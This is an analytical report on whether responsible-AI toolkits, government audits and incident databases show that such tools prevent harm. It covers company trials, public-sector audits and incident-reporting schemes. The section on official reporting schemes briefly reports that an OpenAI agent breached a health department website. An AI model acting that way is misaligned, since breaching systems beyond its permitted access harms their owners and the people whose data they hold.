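RAi UK also describes a workplace trial in which researchers gave a set of cards to delivery managers at Kainos, a technology company. The cards cover 16 aspects of responsible innovation, each with questions to consider and prompts for action. The managers used them on their own projects and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks. They generally liked the cards, and handling physical objects seemed to engage people more than reading points on a board. The main obstacles were the extra time required and uncertainty about how clients would react. The managers also found it hard to identify everyone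 a project might affect.

Eight weeks of real work is a much better test of whether a tool fits into a project than an hour in a laboratory. The evidence consists of the managers' experience of using the cards. Kainos believes the approach can lead to better overall outcomes, and it may be right, but to find out whether the cards improved the projects, the researchers would have needed to include similar projects without cards and measure how each one turned out.

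### Asking staff what they think of a tool

Small studies inside one company are common. In a fairly typical one, *RAI Guidelines*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) drew 22 guidelines from 17 research papers and compared them with international standards and the European Union's AI Act. They put the guidelines into an interactive tool and asked 14 researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company to try it. In interviews, the participants said the guidelines were usable across different jobs and encouraged reflection early in a project.

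The range of participants' jobs is a strength, because many tools make sense only to engineers. But the participants discussed whether the guidelines were relevant to their work, which is easier than following them. An engineer can agree that a team should test for attacks on its model and then skip the test when the launch date moves earlier. Constantinides and colleagues would have needed to return to the participants' projects to find out how often that happened.

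For *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) worked for eight months with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups. Together they produced 132 questions for an agency to discuss before it decides whether to build or deploy an AI system. The questions cover the system's goals, its effects on society, the limits of the data, and how the agency will govern it. The participants considered these questions critical but said agencies were not discussing them deliberately enough.

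The guidebook addresses the first stage in the table above, where validated tools are scarcest. It also includes frontline workers and advocates, whom most toolkits leave out. This makes it more likely that its questions are the right ones, but does not show that agencies make better decisions after discussing them. People who helped write the guidebook may well also rate it more favorably than colleagues who did not.

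The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook. A good pilot would record which proposals an agency changed or dropped, and why. Kawakami and colleagues trace many failures of public-sector AI to decisions at this early stage, so cancelling a few proposals for good reasons could matter more than completing many forms.

### An outside assessment of two systems

A Carnegie Mellon University study, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), went further by examining real systems. The researchers designed a process in which outsiders assess a system at several points in its life. The assessors interview everyone from senior leaders to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then give each topic two ratings, one for how the team worked and one for the result, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, when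 they assess whether a system suits the organization, the first rating depends on whether the team studied how people do the job now, and the second on whether the system fits in with that work.

The researchers tried the process on two systems, each in an organization with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people about the first, a private company's tool for tagging business documents, and seven about the second, a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also showed the process to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance and asked for their opinions.

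The interviews uncovered substantial problems. The company had built the document tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and it had little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. One of its designers described the team as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a frontline worker wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out. These findings are much more useful than a high ease-of-use score because a manager could act on them.

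However, the company had withdrawn the document tool before the researchers arrived. Its staff knew that the project had failed and had probably thought about why, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the rating scale would help staff foresee a failure. The researchers had also used interviews about the document tool to design the scale, so applying it to the same tool was not an independent test.

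The housing tool, which was still in testing, provides the fairer trial, but neither system had a comparison group. An experienced manager talking to the same seven people for an afternoon, without any framework, might have found the same problems. The researchers also did not collect data, performance results or documents for the two systems, so they could not properly test the half of the process that deals with results.

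The experts mostly thought the process was sound and easy to learn, but they judged it after a ten-minute presentation. Some expected different assessors to reach different conclusions, and one warned that the resulting errors could be quite severe. Another could not imagine any organization they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. The people interviewed also had difficulties. A housing worker found some questions so far from how they usually thought about the job that they doubted whether their answers had helped. They also thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all.

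Kim and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their evidence exploratory. They think a true test of effectiveness would be a randomized study lasting several years, in which assessors examine systems, organizations act on the advice, and researchers check whether those systems improve more than others.

### People who think the tools are irrelevant to them

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, set out to study people with little interest in responsible AI, because the people who most need a checklist may be the least likely to volunteer for a study of one. They first spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organization that was trying to introduce responsible-AI practices. The organization had templates, training and a supportive governance team, but most of the data scientists did as little responsible-AI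 work as they could.

One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team completed its templates only after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. Another data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, immediately replied that the project had none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, and that people whose projects did not obviously involve race or gender therefore stopped thinking about privacy, safety and other risks.

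The study covered only one organization, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings. But a participant in an earlier study, whom Nahar and colleagues quote, gave a similar account: "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". If these attitudes are common, improving a checklist's wording will have only a limited effect.

The researchers then ran an experiment to see whether stories could make people take the task more seriously. They recruited 31 practitioners, advertising the study as about evaluating machine learning in general so that it would not attract only enthusiasts. A software fault made two participants' data unusable, leaving 29. Each participant completed two parts of Microsoft's responsible-AI impact assessment for a current project of their own. The assessment asks who might be harmed and how.

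Everyone did the first part with the template alone. For the second part, the researchers randomly gave some participants plain stories about possible harms and others what they called "sticky" stories. A language model wrote both kinds. For the plain ones, it simply received an instruction to describe harms from the participant's project. The sticky ones came from a longer process:

1. The model listed the people the project might affect, including some whom its developers would probably overlook.
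2. It wrote a story for each combination of a type of harm and a group of people, and then wrote more surprising versions.
3. The software picked out the most unusual stories, and the model made them more specific.
4. The model chose the two stories with the most serious harm.

In one example, an AI system schedules lift repairs based on usage. It keeps postponing work on an accessible lift that only one disabled employee needs, until the lift breaks down with him inside. A developer of maintenance software who has never considered it a matter of fairness might well pay attention to that example.

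The sticky stories had a large effect:

| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first part, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first part | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The researchers put the probability of a difference this large at about 2 in 10,000 if the two kinds of story were equally good at bringing out new categories of harm.

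The participants received either plain or sticky stories at random, so the comparison between the two is fair. The comparison between stories and no stories is weaker because everyone worked without stories first. By the second part, they had practised the task but may also have been tired. Every participant had the template throughout, so we can't know from this experiment how many harms they would have found without it. Nahar and colleagues do cite earlier work in which a template for describing datasets helped bring out ethical concerns.

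The results for the template alone are not encouraging, since six of the 29 participants left the harms section blank in the first part. Five of those six then received sticky stories, and all five listed at least one harm. One of the five, who worked on software that generates code, had spent two minutes on the first part and dismissed the whole subject. This participant found the stories implausible but conceded that a model could fit English too closely and that this was a real problem.

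A longer list of harms is not necessarily better. The sticky stories are designed to be alarming, and the researchers found that some were too dramatic for people to relate to. A language model they used as a judge rated 89% of the sticky stories as relevant to the project, compared with 98% of the plain ones. A team could spend its time on a spectacular but very unlikely harm and leave a dull but common one, such as an outdated benefit rule, unfixed. Finding out whether the longer lists are better would require checking which of the listed harms were real.

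Two months later, the researchers asked 25 participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described concrete steps, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking data more strictly. The three who had read plain stories reported vague intentions or no change. This is promising, but people who had done something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked their answers.

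Five participants in the experiment turned out to be committed to responsible AI already. They engaged seriously with the task regardless of the kind of story, which made no substantial difference to the harms they found. If most studies recruit people like them, a tool may look excellent in testing but help the average team very little, particularly once a government makes it compulsory.

### The toolmakers' reply

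Berman and colleagues, who have built responsible-AI tools themselves, argue that usability studies help to get tools adopted and that tests of effectiveness should add to them, not replace them. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that toolmakers test the wrong thing, because a form that nobody can complete will not prevent any incidents, and there is no point in spending years measuring its effect. Berman and colleagues also acknowledge that too much emphasis on evaluation could discourage people from trying new ideas.

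Outcome trials are difficult as well as expensive. Researchers struggle to get access to developers at work, and companies may not want outsiders to see their mistakes. The tool or the team's way of building software may change during the trial. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether development has become more responsible, or on what comparison group to use. The same small team often builds and evaluates a tool, with little money for either.

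These are good reasons to test usability first, but they don't justify testing only usability, because ease of use can conflict with effectiveness. In one publication that Berman and colleagues reviewed, researchers compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation made people more efficient but could leave them understanding less, because they explored less for themselves. A toolmaker who tested only for convenience would choose the automated version.

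Toolmakers also need not pay for evaluations themselves. Berman and colleagues point to education, where the US government's What Works Clearinghouse reviews studies of teaching programmes against common standards, and to World Bank funds that pay for evaluations of development projects. Medical researchers have compared patients' outcomes with and without surgical checklists. A government that requires hundreds of teams to complete an assessment could presumably afford to test whether the assessment helps.

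Researchers could also run studies that fall between a one-hour usability test and a trial lasting several years. Berman and colleagues recommend that toolmakers write down each step by which a tool should produce its benefit and, where possible, test every step. To test whether using a toolkit helps teams find problems, a trial could give 40 teams the same benefits chatbot with ten hidden faults, such as an outdated rule or worse answers for reservists. Half the teams would use the toolkit and half would work as they normally do. With three people in each team and one day for the task, the trial would take 120 working days of staff time.

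If teams with the toolkit found seven faults on average and teams without it found five, the toolkit would have helped people find real problems, not just write longer lists. The researchers could add harmless features that look suspicious to see whether the toolkit also caused more false alarms. They would still need to follow real projects to learn whether teams close to a launch fix the faults they find.

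## Audits of whether agencies do what the tools ask

Auditors have found US agencies running AI systems without the assessments, records or approvals that official policy calls for. Their reports mostly examine whether agencies use the tools at all. None of the audits discussed here compared incident rates between systems that complied and systems that did not.

An auditor can check the form, the system or the outcome. For the benefits chatbot, checking the form means asking for the completed assessment. Checking the system could mean marking a sample of the chatbot's answers or finding out who can change the rule library. Checking the outcome would mean finding the families who lost money because of a wrong answer. That could take months, since many of them would never learn that the chatbot had misled them.

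### Ten military projects

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 is the main audit of the US military's responsible-AI policy. A Senate report on the 2025 defense authorization bill requested the audit, which took about two years. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department and asked each about one AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were five armed services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force), two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the commands for cyber and special operations. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

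Several of the questions concerned the six tenets that the department set out in 2021 to guide its work on responsible AI, one of which is governance. EconoTimes gives these results:

| Question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Will the system's outputs be continuously monitored after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
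| Does the component's guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine had done this |
| Has the component taken steps in its guidance to set up oversight activities? | Seven had done this |

The components had made more progress on governance than on the projects themselves. Nine had an oversight body or had started on one, but four had not identified the operational risks of the project GAO asked about, so at least three of the nine had not identified those risks. Some projects may have been at an early stage, when a team could reasonably have little to report.

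These are officials' answers about their own work, not tests of the systems, and they could be wrong in either direction. A "no" does not prove the team was careless, because a targeting project might go through strict weapons testing without having any requirement that matches the tenets. A "yes" may not mean much either, since an office that had written down one operational risk and missed five others could truthfully say it had identified risks.

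The three components that did not know about monitoring raise a different concern, because the toolkit includes a step for naming who monitors a system, and a team that had completed it should have had an answer. But the person who filled in the survey may not have been the one who would run the system.

The survey establishes that some military AI projects, including some in large and well-funded services, lacked these basic elements. GAO cautioned that the ten projects can't show how common these problems are across the department. They make up less than 3% of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. In a random sample, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO did not pick the ten at random, so the uncertainty is even greater.

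GAO ran the survey from 12 June to 14 August 2025, although it updated its project summaries to March 2026. The survey answers therefore came before the January 2026 strategy that put speed first, and they can't show whether that strategy made practice worse. They would be a useful baseline if GAO put the same questions to the same components again.

Two responses help explain why a willing team might still fail to do what the toolkit asks. The Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment, so a team there could have no way to run the software the toolkit recommends. The Air Force said that industry partners' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A team that buys such a model can honestly write only "unknown" on its data card. Solving these problems would take approved software on the Marine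 Corps' classified networks and contracts that give the Air Force access to the missing information, rather than better instructions.

### The council, the vacancies and the unfinished plan

GAO also examined the Responsible AI Working Council, the components' joint forum, which dates from May 2021 and is supposed to help these teams. CDAO officials said the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO surveyed the components near the end of that gap.

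The officials blamed competing work, including the generative-AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk. If they are right, writing a new tool took time away from helping people use the existing ones. An office can easily make this choice because a toolkit, unlike a meeting, is a visible product with a release date.

Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. According to Bot Mutiny, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the department's 2022 implementation plan. The Air Force struggled to get examples of good practice from other components while building its own governance structure. The council has resumed but still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

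The shortage of staff probably made this harder to avoid. A 2023 memo authorized ten responsible-AI posts at CDAO, including an AI ethicist, but the office had filled three by February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering.

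CDAO's records also listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan (45%) as incomplete in April 2026. This is evidence that the department had not built everything it had promised, but it does not measure the plan's effectiveness or the safety of the department's systems. Each line counts equally in the percentage, although the lines vary in difficulty. According to GAO, one of the first that the department finished was for components to appoint or hire someone to lead on responsible AI. That is much easier than developing a reliable way to test a model.

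The Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the workforce needs, but GAO lists both as open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations, since agreement has not always led to quick action. In an earlier review of the AI workforce, GAO recommended a timeline for defining which staff count as part of that workforce. The department partly agreed. In August 2024, it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, it had sent GAO nothing further.

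The department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) records promised corrections separately from verified ones. In its 2024 evaluation of how CDAO governs and buys AI, DoD OIG marked one part of its recommendation "closed" because inspectors had verified the correction. It marked the other part only "resolved", which means management had agreed to act or had proposed a remedy. A reader who saw only that the department "agreed" with an audit could easily mistake a resolved recommendation for a closed one.

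### Missing records at the tax agency

An agency may carry out checks without documenting them. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manages AI risks, in a report that Targeted News Service dates to 24 September 2026. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that four of five cases had no testing documents. But the inspectors learned from interviews with program managers and data scientists that the agency had been checking the quality of its data. The 80% failure rate therefore applies to the records, and the rate for the checks themselves could be much lower.

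The missing records still matter because without them an outsider can't tell a month of careful testing from a quick look at a spreadsheet, and the next analyst can't repeat the test after the data changes. Staff losses make this worse, since the agency may have to start again when someone who ran an unrecorded check leaves. In a March 2026 audit, GAO found that job cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop its AI tools.

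IRS officials accepted that better documents would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made improving the documents a priority. They agreed with the inspectors' recommendation to standardize the checks and record the results, and said they had already done both.

The absence of impact assessments is a more serious finding than the absence of testing records. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The IRS told the inspectors that it would complete assessments for high-impact systems already in use "as of November 2026". Federal rules require an agency to finish the assessment before it deploys such a system. A late assessment can still find a problem, but the problem may already have affected people. Recommending cancellation is also harder once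 staff use the system every day.

Nobody can say exactly what share of its AI systems the IRS has assessed without a complete list of them. GAO counted 126 active uses in the agency's inventory in June 2025. The public could see only 61, because the other 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development. GAO also found that the inventory omitted some of the agency's uses of AI. Suppose an agency has assessed 50 of the 100 systems on its list but has left another 25 unassessed systems off it. The agency would report a rate of 50%, when the true rate is 40%. An agency with a poor inventory can therefore look more compliant than one that has searched thoroughly for its systems.

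GAO made eight recommendations, including a proper quality check on inventory entries and clearer internal instructions about what to include. The IRS agreed with all eight, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*.

### Minimum practices, waivers and the label that triggers them

The rules that the IRS was late in following come from an April 2025 memorandum by the White House budget office and apply across the civilian government. They are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as critical infrastructure or people's access to housing, credit, jobs or public services. Agencies must decide whether each system qualifies and, if it does, complete an impact assessment before deployment and follow a set of minimum practices for managing risk. They had until 3 April 2026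 to put those practices in place.

An agency can also comply by having its chief AI officer waive particular requirements for an AI system, after writing a risk assessment specific to that system. According to a July 2025 GAO report, the agency must then track the waiver, publish a summary where the law allows, and send the budget office its justification within 30 days. The March 2024 rules that the memorandum replaced also let agencies ask for up to one more year to comply.

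Waivers make sense when a requirement would do harm. For example, if a hospital's early-warning system is catching dangerous infections, switching it off because one test is unfinished could kill patients. But a system with a waiver counts as compliant even though it lacks the safeguard, so an auditor who counts only compliant systems will overestimate how many have it. The IRS's own rules provide for independent reviews of high-impact uses and waivers, and they let a senior official certify pilot projects to proceed without one or more of the minimum practices. A useful audit would separately list systems that follow every practice, pilots, systems with waivers and systems that nobody has assessed.

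The label matters even more than the waiver, because a system that an agency does not label high-impact needs no waiver. The news site FedScoop found at least 16 IRS uses involving information technology in the Treasury Department's inventory, and only one had the label. The others may be classified correctly, since much of this work is internal, but an auditor would have to examine them to find out. IRS policy does allow officials to overrule a decision that a system is not high-impact. Canada's assessment has a similar weakness, because a team that underrates its system's impact can escape outside review.

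### What inspectors found at the Agriculture Department

Inspectors at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) checked whether the department was deciding which of its AI uses were high-impact. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) covers all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational. The inspectors picked eight whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact and asked for the evidence behind the department's classification. The department's technology office had not performed or documented the reviews as required. Because the inspectors chose likely candidates, the result is weak evidence about the other 74, but these eight were the cases where skipping the review was most likely to matter.

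The inspectors also checked the department against seven requirements of the memorandum. It had met four by appointing a chief AI officer, writing a compliance plan, and publishing an AI strategy and an annual inventory. It had missed the deadlines for the other three, which were updating its internal policies, writing a policy on generative AI, and putting the minimum practices in place for high-impact systems. A small central office could meet the first four requirements without speaking to most of the teams that run AI, but the minimum practices require work on the individual systems where an incident would start.

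The inspectors did their fieldwork from July 2025 to March 2026, before the 3 April deadline for the minimum practices, so the department might have finished some work relevant to that last failure that they did not see. They discussed their results with officials on 23 April and published them on 12 May, and the department agreed with the finding.

The largest failure involved ordinary computer security. Of the 82 systems, 73 had started operating without the required security approval, called an authorization to operate. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in the department's tracking system, so only seven of the 82 (9%) had both the approval and the records. The department's regulation on these approvals dates from 2014, so the failure is hard to blame on the AI rules being new.

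USDA OIG attributed the problems to a decision to prioritize adopting AI over the controls. It warned that the systems "could be vulnerable". The inspectors checked whether approvals and records existed, and did not report that anyone had broken into an unapproved system. Approval status does not establish whether a system is secure, but no senior official had formally accepted the risks of running the 73 systems that lacked approval.

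The department agreed with all four recommendations and set itself deadlines:

- **By 30 June 2026:** a checklist for every technology purchase, to confirm that any AI is in the inventory and that someone has decided whether it is high-impact.
- **By 30 September 2026:** a department-wide rule requiring an impact assessment template for all AI uses.
- **By 31 December 2026:** updated policies, and a process for reviewing security approvals when AI enters a system.

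Teams have more reason to complete this checklist than most checklists, because the chief AI officer or a delegate will use it to approve or refuse each submission. But it covers purchases, so it could miss a free chatbot an employee opens in a web browser, or an AI feature a supplier adds to software the department already owns. The inspectors had warned about such unapproved AI. The department compiles its inventory by asking the people responsible for each AI use to report it once a year, and the inspectors could not confirm that the list was complete.

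In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI at 20 agencies, but 15 agencies' inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO made 35 recommendations to address these problems and other requirements that agencies had not met.

### Audits that examined the systems themselves

Some auditors have checked more than whether a document exists. GAO assessed a US Department of Homeland Security AI tool that detects personal information in cybersecurity data against 11 key practices from GAO's own accountability framework. According to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, the department had fully implemented four of the practices and partly implemented five. It had not implemented the other two, documenting the sources of the data used to develop the tool and assessing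 whether that data was reliable.

These two gaps are better evidence about the tool than a missing signature would be. If the developers trained it on messages that rarely contained foreign names, for example, it might miss them. But the audit judged how the department had developed and managed the tool. To measure how often the tool missed personal information, auditors would have needed to run it on messages in which that information had already been identified.

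In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the government's spending and performance, checked nine algorithms against requirements on governance, data and models, privacy and computer security. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to problems that ranged from poor control over an algorithm's performance to bias, data leaks and unauthorized access. The auditors chose the nine algorithms themselves, so the failure rate may not hold for Dutch government algorithms in general.

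An audit of this depth can catch differences between an agency's written assessment and its practice. Suppose the benefits office states in its assessment that only two officers can edit the rule library. An auditor who reads only the assessment will mark that item as complete, but one who checks the system's account list might find 40 people with access, including some who left years ago. That weakness could lead to an incident, but finding it does not show that one has occurred.

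Auditors can examine only a limited number of systems in depth, so the Netherlands Court of Audit used a survey to cover the whole central government. In *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), 70 organizations reported 433 AI systems. They had not weighed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. The survey covered far more of the government than the nine audits did, but it depended on organizations knowing which systems they had and describing them accurately. The two methods work well together, since a survey can identify systems without assessments and auditors can then examine a sample of them.

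### Public records in the UK and Canada

Publishing the forms lets outsiders do some of the auditing. The UK requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. An earlier National Audit Office survey of 87 public bodies found that 32 were using AI.

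The two figures are not directly comparable, because one body can publish several records and many AI uses fall outside the rule. An internal tool that summarizes meetings, for example, would probably not need a record. The committee still had good reason to ask departments what was missing, given the low number. A full set of records would show what the government was using and who was responsible for it, but an accurate record does not mean that a tool is reliable.

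Canadian departments had published about 20 Algorithmic Impact Assessments by 2024. That year a register run by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University listed about 300 automated tools in Canadian government. Many of these tools may fall outside the Canadian directive, so a researcher counting missing assessments would have to exclude those tools and then look for an assessment of each of the others.

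The distribution of published assessments across the four impact levels is also hard to interpret without that work. If most are Level I or II, it could mean that departments use automation cautiously, underrate their systems, or have not published assessments of their riskier systems. Outside experts could test the second explanation by rescoring a random sample. Testing the third requires a list of systems from a source other than the assessments.

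### Do compulsory tools do better?

The audits do not show whether compulsory tools achieve higher compliance than voluntary ones, because auditors measured different things in each setting. In a survey about broad principles, four of ten military components said that no requirements matched a set of tenets. At the Agriculture Department, auditors looked for a specific document, a security approval, and 73 of 82 systems lacked one.

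A compulsory rule gives auditors specific requirements to check. The Agriculture Department's inspectors could list seven duties with their deadlines and identify which ones the department had missed. A military team that ignores CDAO's toolkit has broken no rule, so an auditor can only describe what the team did instead. The Defense Department is also exempt from the public inventory requirement that covers civilian agencies, so outsiders have less to check.

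In its 2026 report on buying AI, GAO found that four agencies were not prepared to collect lessons learned from their purchases, because their policies did not require it. One was the Defense Department, which advises teams in its toolkit to budget for sharing lessons. That advice had evidently not become routine in purchasing.

But agencies don't always follow compulsory rules. The Agriculture Department systems were already running when inspectors discovered that they had no approval. The consequences of missing a deadline probably matter more than whether the policy uses the word "must". If a system can't connect to the network without approval, the team has to get approval before launching it. If the only consequence is a critical report two years later, a busy manager may reasonably decide that other work is more urgent.

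Leaders' priorities also seem to matter under both kinds of regime. USDA inspectors said the department had put adoption ahead of controls, and the Pentagon now tells staff that moving too slowly is the greater danger. FedScoop reports that the inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) concluded that leaders' emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation had influenced decisions about oversight of AI chat tools in its hospitals and clinics. The inspector general was concerned that leaders had not recognized how staff were using the tools in high-impact ways, and that risk management was insufficient as a result.

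Required safeguards can also harm people by delaying useful tools, such as one that helps doctors find the right treatment. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies told GAO in 2025 that existing federal policy, such as rules on data privacy, could be an obstacle to using generative AI. An audit that counts missing forms can't show whether a safeguard does more good than harm, because it doesn't measure the harm the safeguard prevents or the benefit lost to delay.

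### From compliance to incidents

The VA audit comes closest to connecting risk management with harm. The inspector said that a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns "could improve clinical use and prevent future patient safety events". This is plausible. For example, if a chat tool kept leaving a drug allergy out of its summaries, someone who saw reports from 50 clinics would recognize a fault that one doctor might treat as a slip. But the inspector would have needed to compare clinics with and without such monitoring to show that it prevents these events.

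Even an auditor who wants to look at outcomes may find no usable data. Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that when the tax inspector general examined the IRS's chatbots, the agency's performance data was too unreliable for the IRS to tell whether they worked well. An agency that can't measure how well a chatbot performs will struggle even more to count the taxpayers who followed a wrong answer.

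Even with good records, an agency may have too few systems to show whether a requirement reduces incidents. The Agriculture Department had nine systems with a security approval and 73 without one. Suppose that approval makes no difference and that 5% of systems have an incident each year. The department would then expect about four incidents a year among the 73 systems, but there would be a 63% chance of none among the nine (0.95 to the power of 9). The approvals could easily appear to have prevented every incident even though they had no effect. The department may also have approved its most important systems first, in which case the two groups would have differed from the start.

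Auditors could combine inventories from many departments to get larger groups of systems to compare. They already collect the dates of assessments and approvals, so they would mainly need to add each system's incidents and usage. The comparison would work only if the departments noticed and counted incidents in the same way.

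## Incident records and surveys

The largest public collections of AI incidents come mostly from news reports. They are useful for learning how AI systems fail, but their totals can't show whether government toolkits prevent incidents, because the collections leave out systems that never failed and rarely record whether anyone had assessed the ones that did.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a case where an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way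 without the AI. They group all articles about one event under one incident number and do not rule on whether the allegations are true.

Those numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The total may be slightly lower because editors sometimes merge duplicates.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that relies on software instead of editors. A news service first processes more than 150,000 articles a day. A small language model then discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify the individual articles about each event, and the event receives the most common label.

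In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The hazards include Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years, so the total is a very poor count of harmful events.

### Official reporting schemes

Several governments have written reporting duties into law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The European Union's AI Act sets a deadline of two days for reporting a "serious incident" that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days for one involving a death and 15 days for any other. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition.

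These schemes will not necessarily give researchers better incident totals. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European reports go to the authorities, not the public. The California duty falls on model developers, so a benefits office that only runs a chatbot would not have to report anything. Australia's planned AI safety regulator, which is to require rapid incident reporting, may be more relevant to government systems. The prime minister announced it in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website.

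The definitions differ enough to change the count for a single system. This is how four events involving the benefits chatbot would probably be classified, if the databases learned of them:

| Event | AIID | OECD | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family follows a wrong deadline and loses a grant | Incident | Incident | Only if the harm is serious or breaches fundamental-rights law |
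| An officer happens to notice the wrong deadline before the family acts | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | No |
| The chatbot's own rule check blocks the wrong answer | Not an incident | Not an incident | No |
| A newspaper warns that a planned chatbot could mislead families | An "issue", which the AIID keeps separate | Hazard | No |

The second and third rows could mislead someone who used the AIID to evaluate a toolkit. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, so a built-in safeguard that works as designed usually leaves no record. Suppose the office adds an automatic rule check because of a toolkit, and the check catches the same errors that an alert officer used to catch. Recorded incidents would fall, although no more families would be protected than before. The office would still be better off, since it would no longer depend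 on one officer's attention.

### What the totals leave out

The most obvious gap in the incident records is the number of systems in use. If the AIID held 30 incidents involving benefits chatbots and 10 involving résumé filters, the chatbots might be more dangerous, or there might be ten times as many of them. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. A count of systems would only partly measure exposure, because a chatbot that answers 2,000 enquiries a week has far more chances to harm someone than a tool an office uses twice a month.

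The totals also depend on press attention. TIME reported that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that this partly reflected more media coverage. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks 14 themes by share of coverage, so a theme's share can fall even when its number of cases rises, if another theme grows faster.

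Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Between May and July 2026 the AIID added 148 incidents, including a cluster about AI-generated political videos in Kosovo. Atherton says that reports about an election there led him to search local coverage and work backwards. His search preserved cases that the international press had mostly missed, but the cluster does not show whether Kosovo has more incidents than its neighbours.

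Harms from government systems may be especially easy to miss. Only eight of the 148 new incidents were in the group on public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions, and one of those concerned moderation on Discord, a private chat service. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the AIID may underrepresent harms "unfolding as ordinary administration". A family that misses a grant because of a wrong deadline, for example, is probably less likely to make the news than a robotaxi in a flooded road.

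Incident totals also don't reflect how many people each event affected. The AIID recorded one incident when Discord's software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and one when a delivery robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. A toolkit that prevented the Discord error would have spared thousands of people but lowered the total by only one. The OECD monitor lists as a single incident a survey that found 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI had later been asked to return. It can also count one event twice, because articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry.

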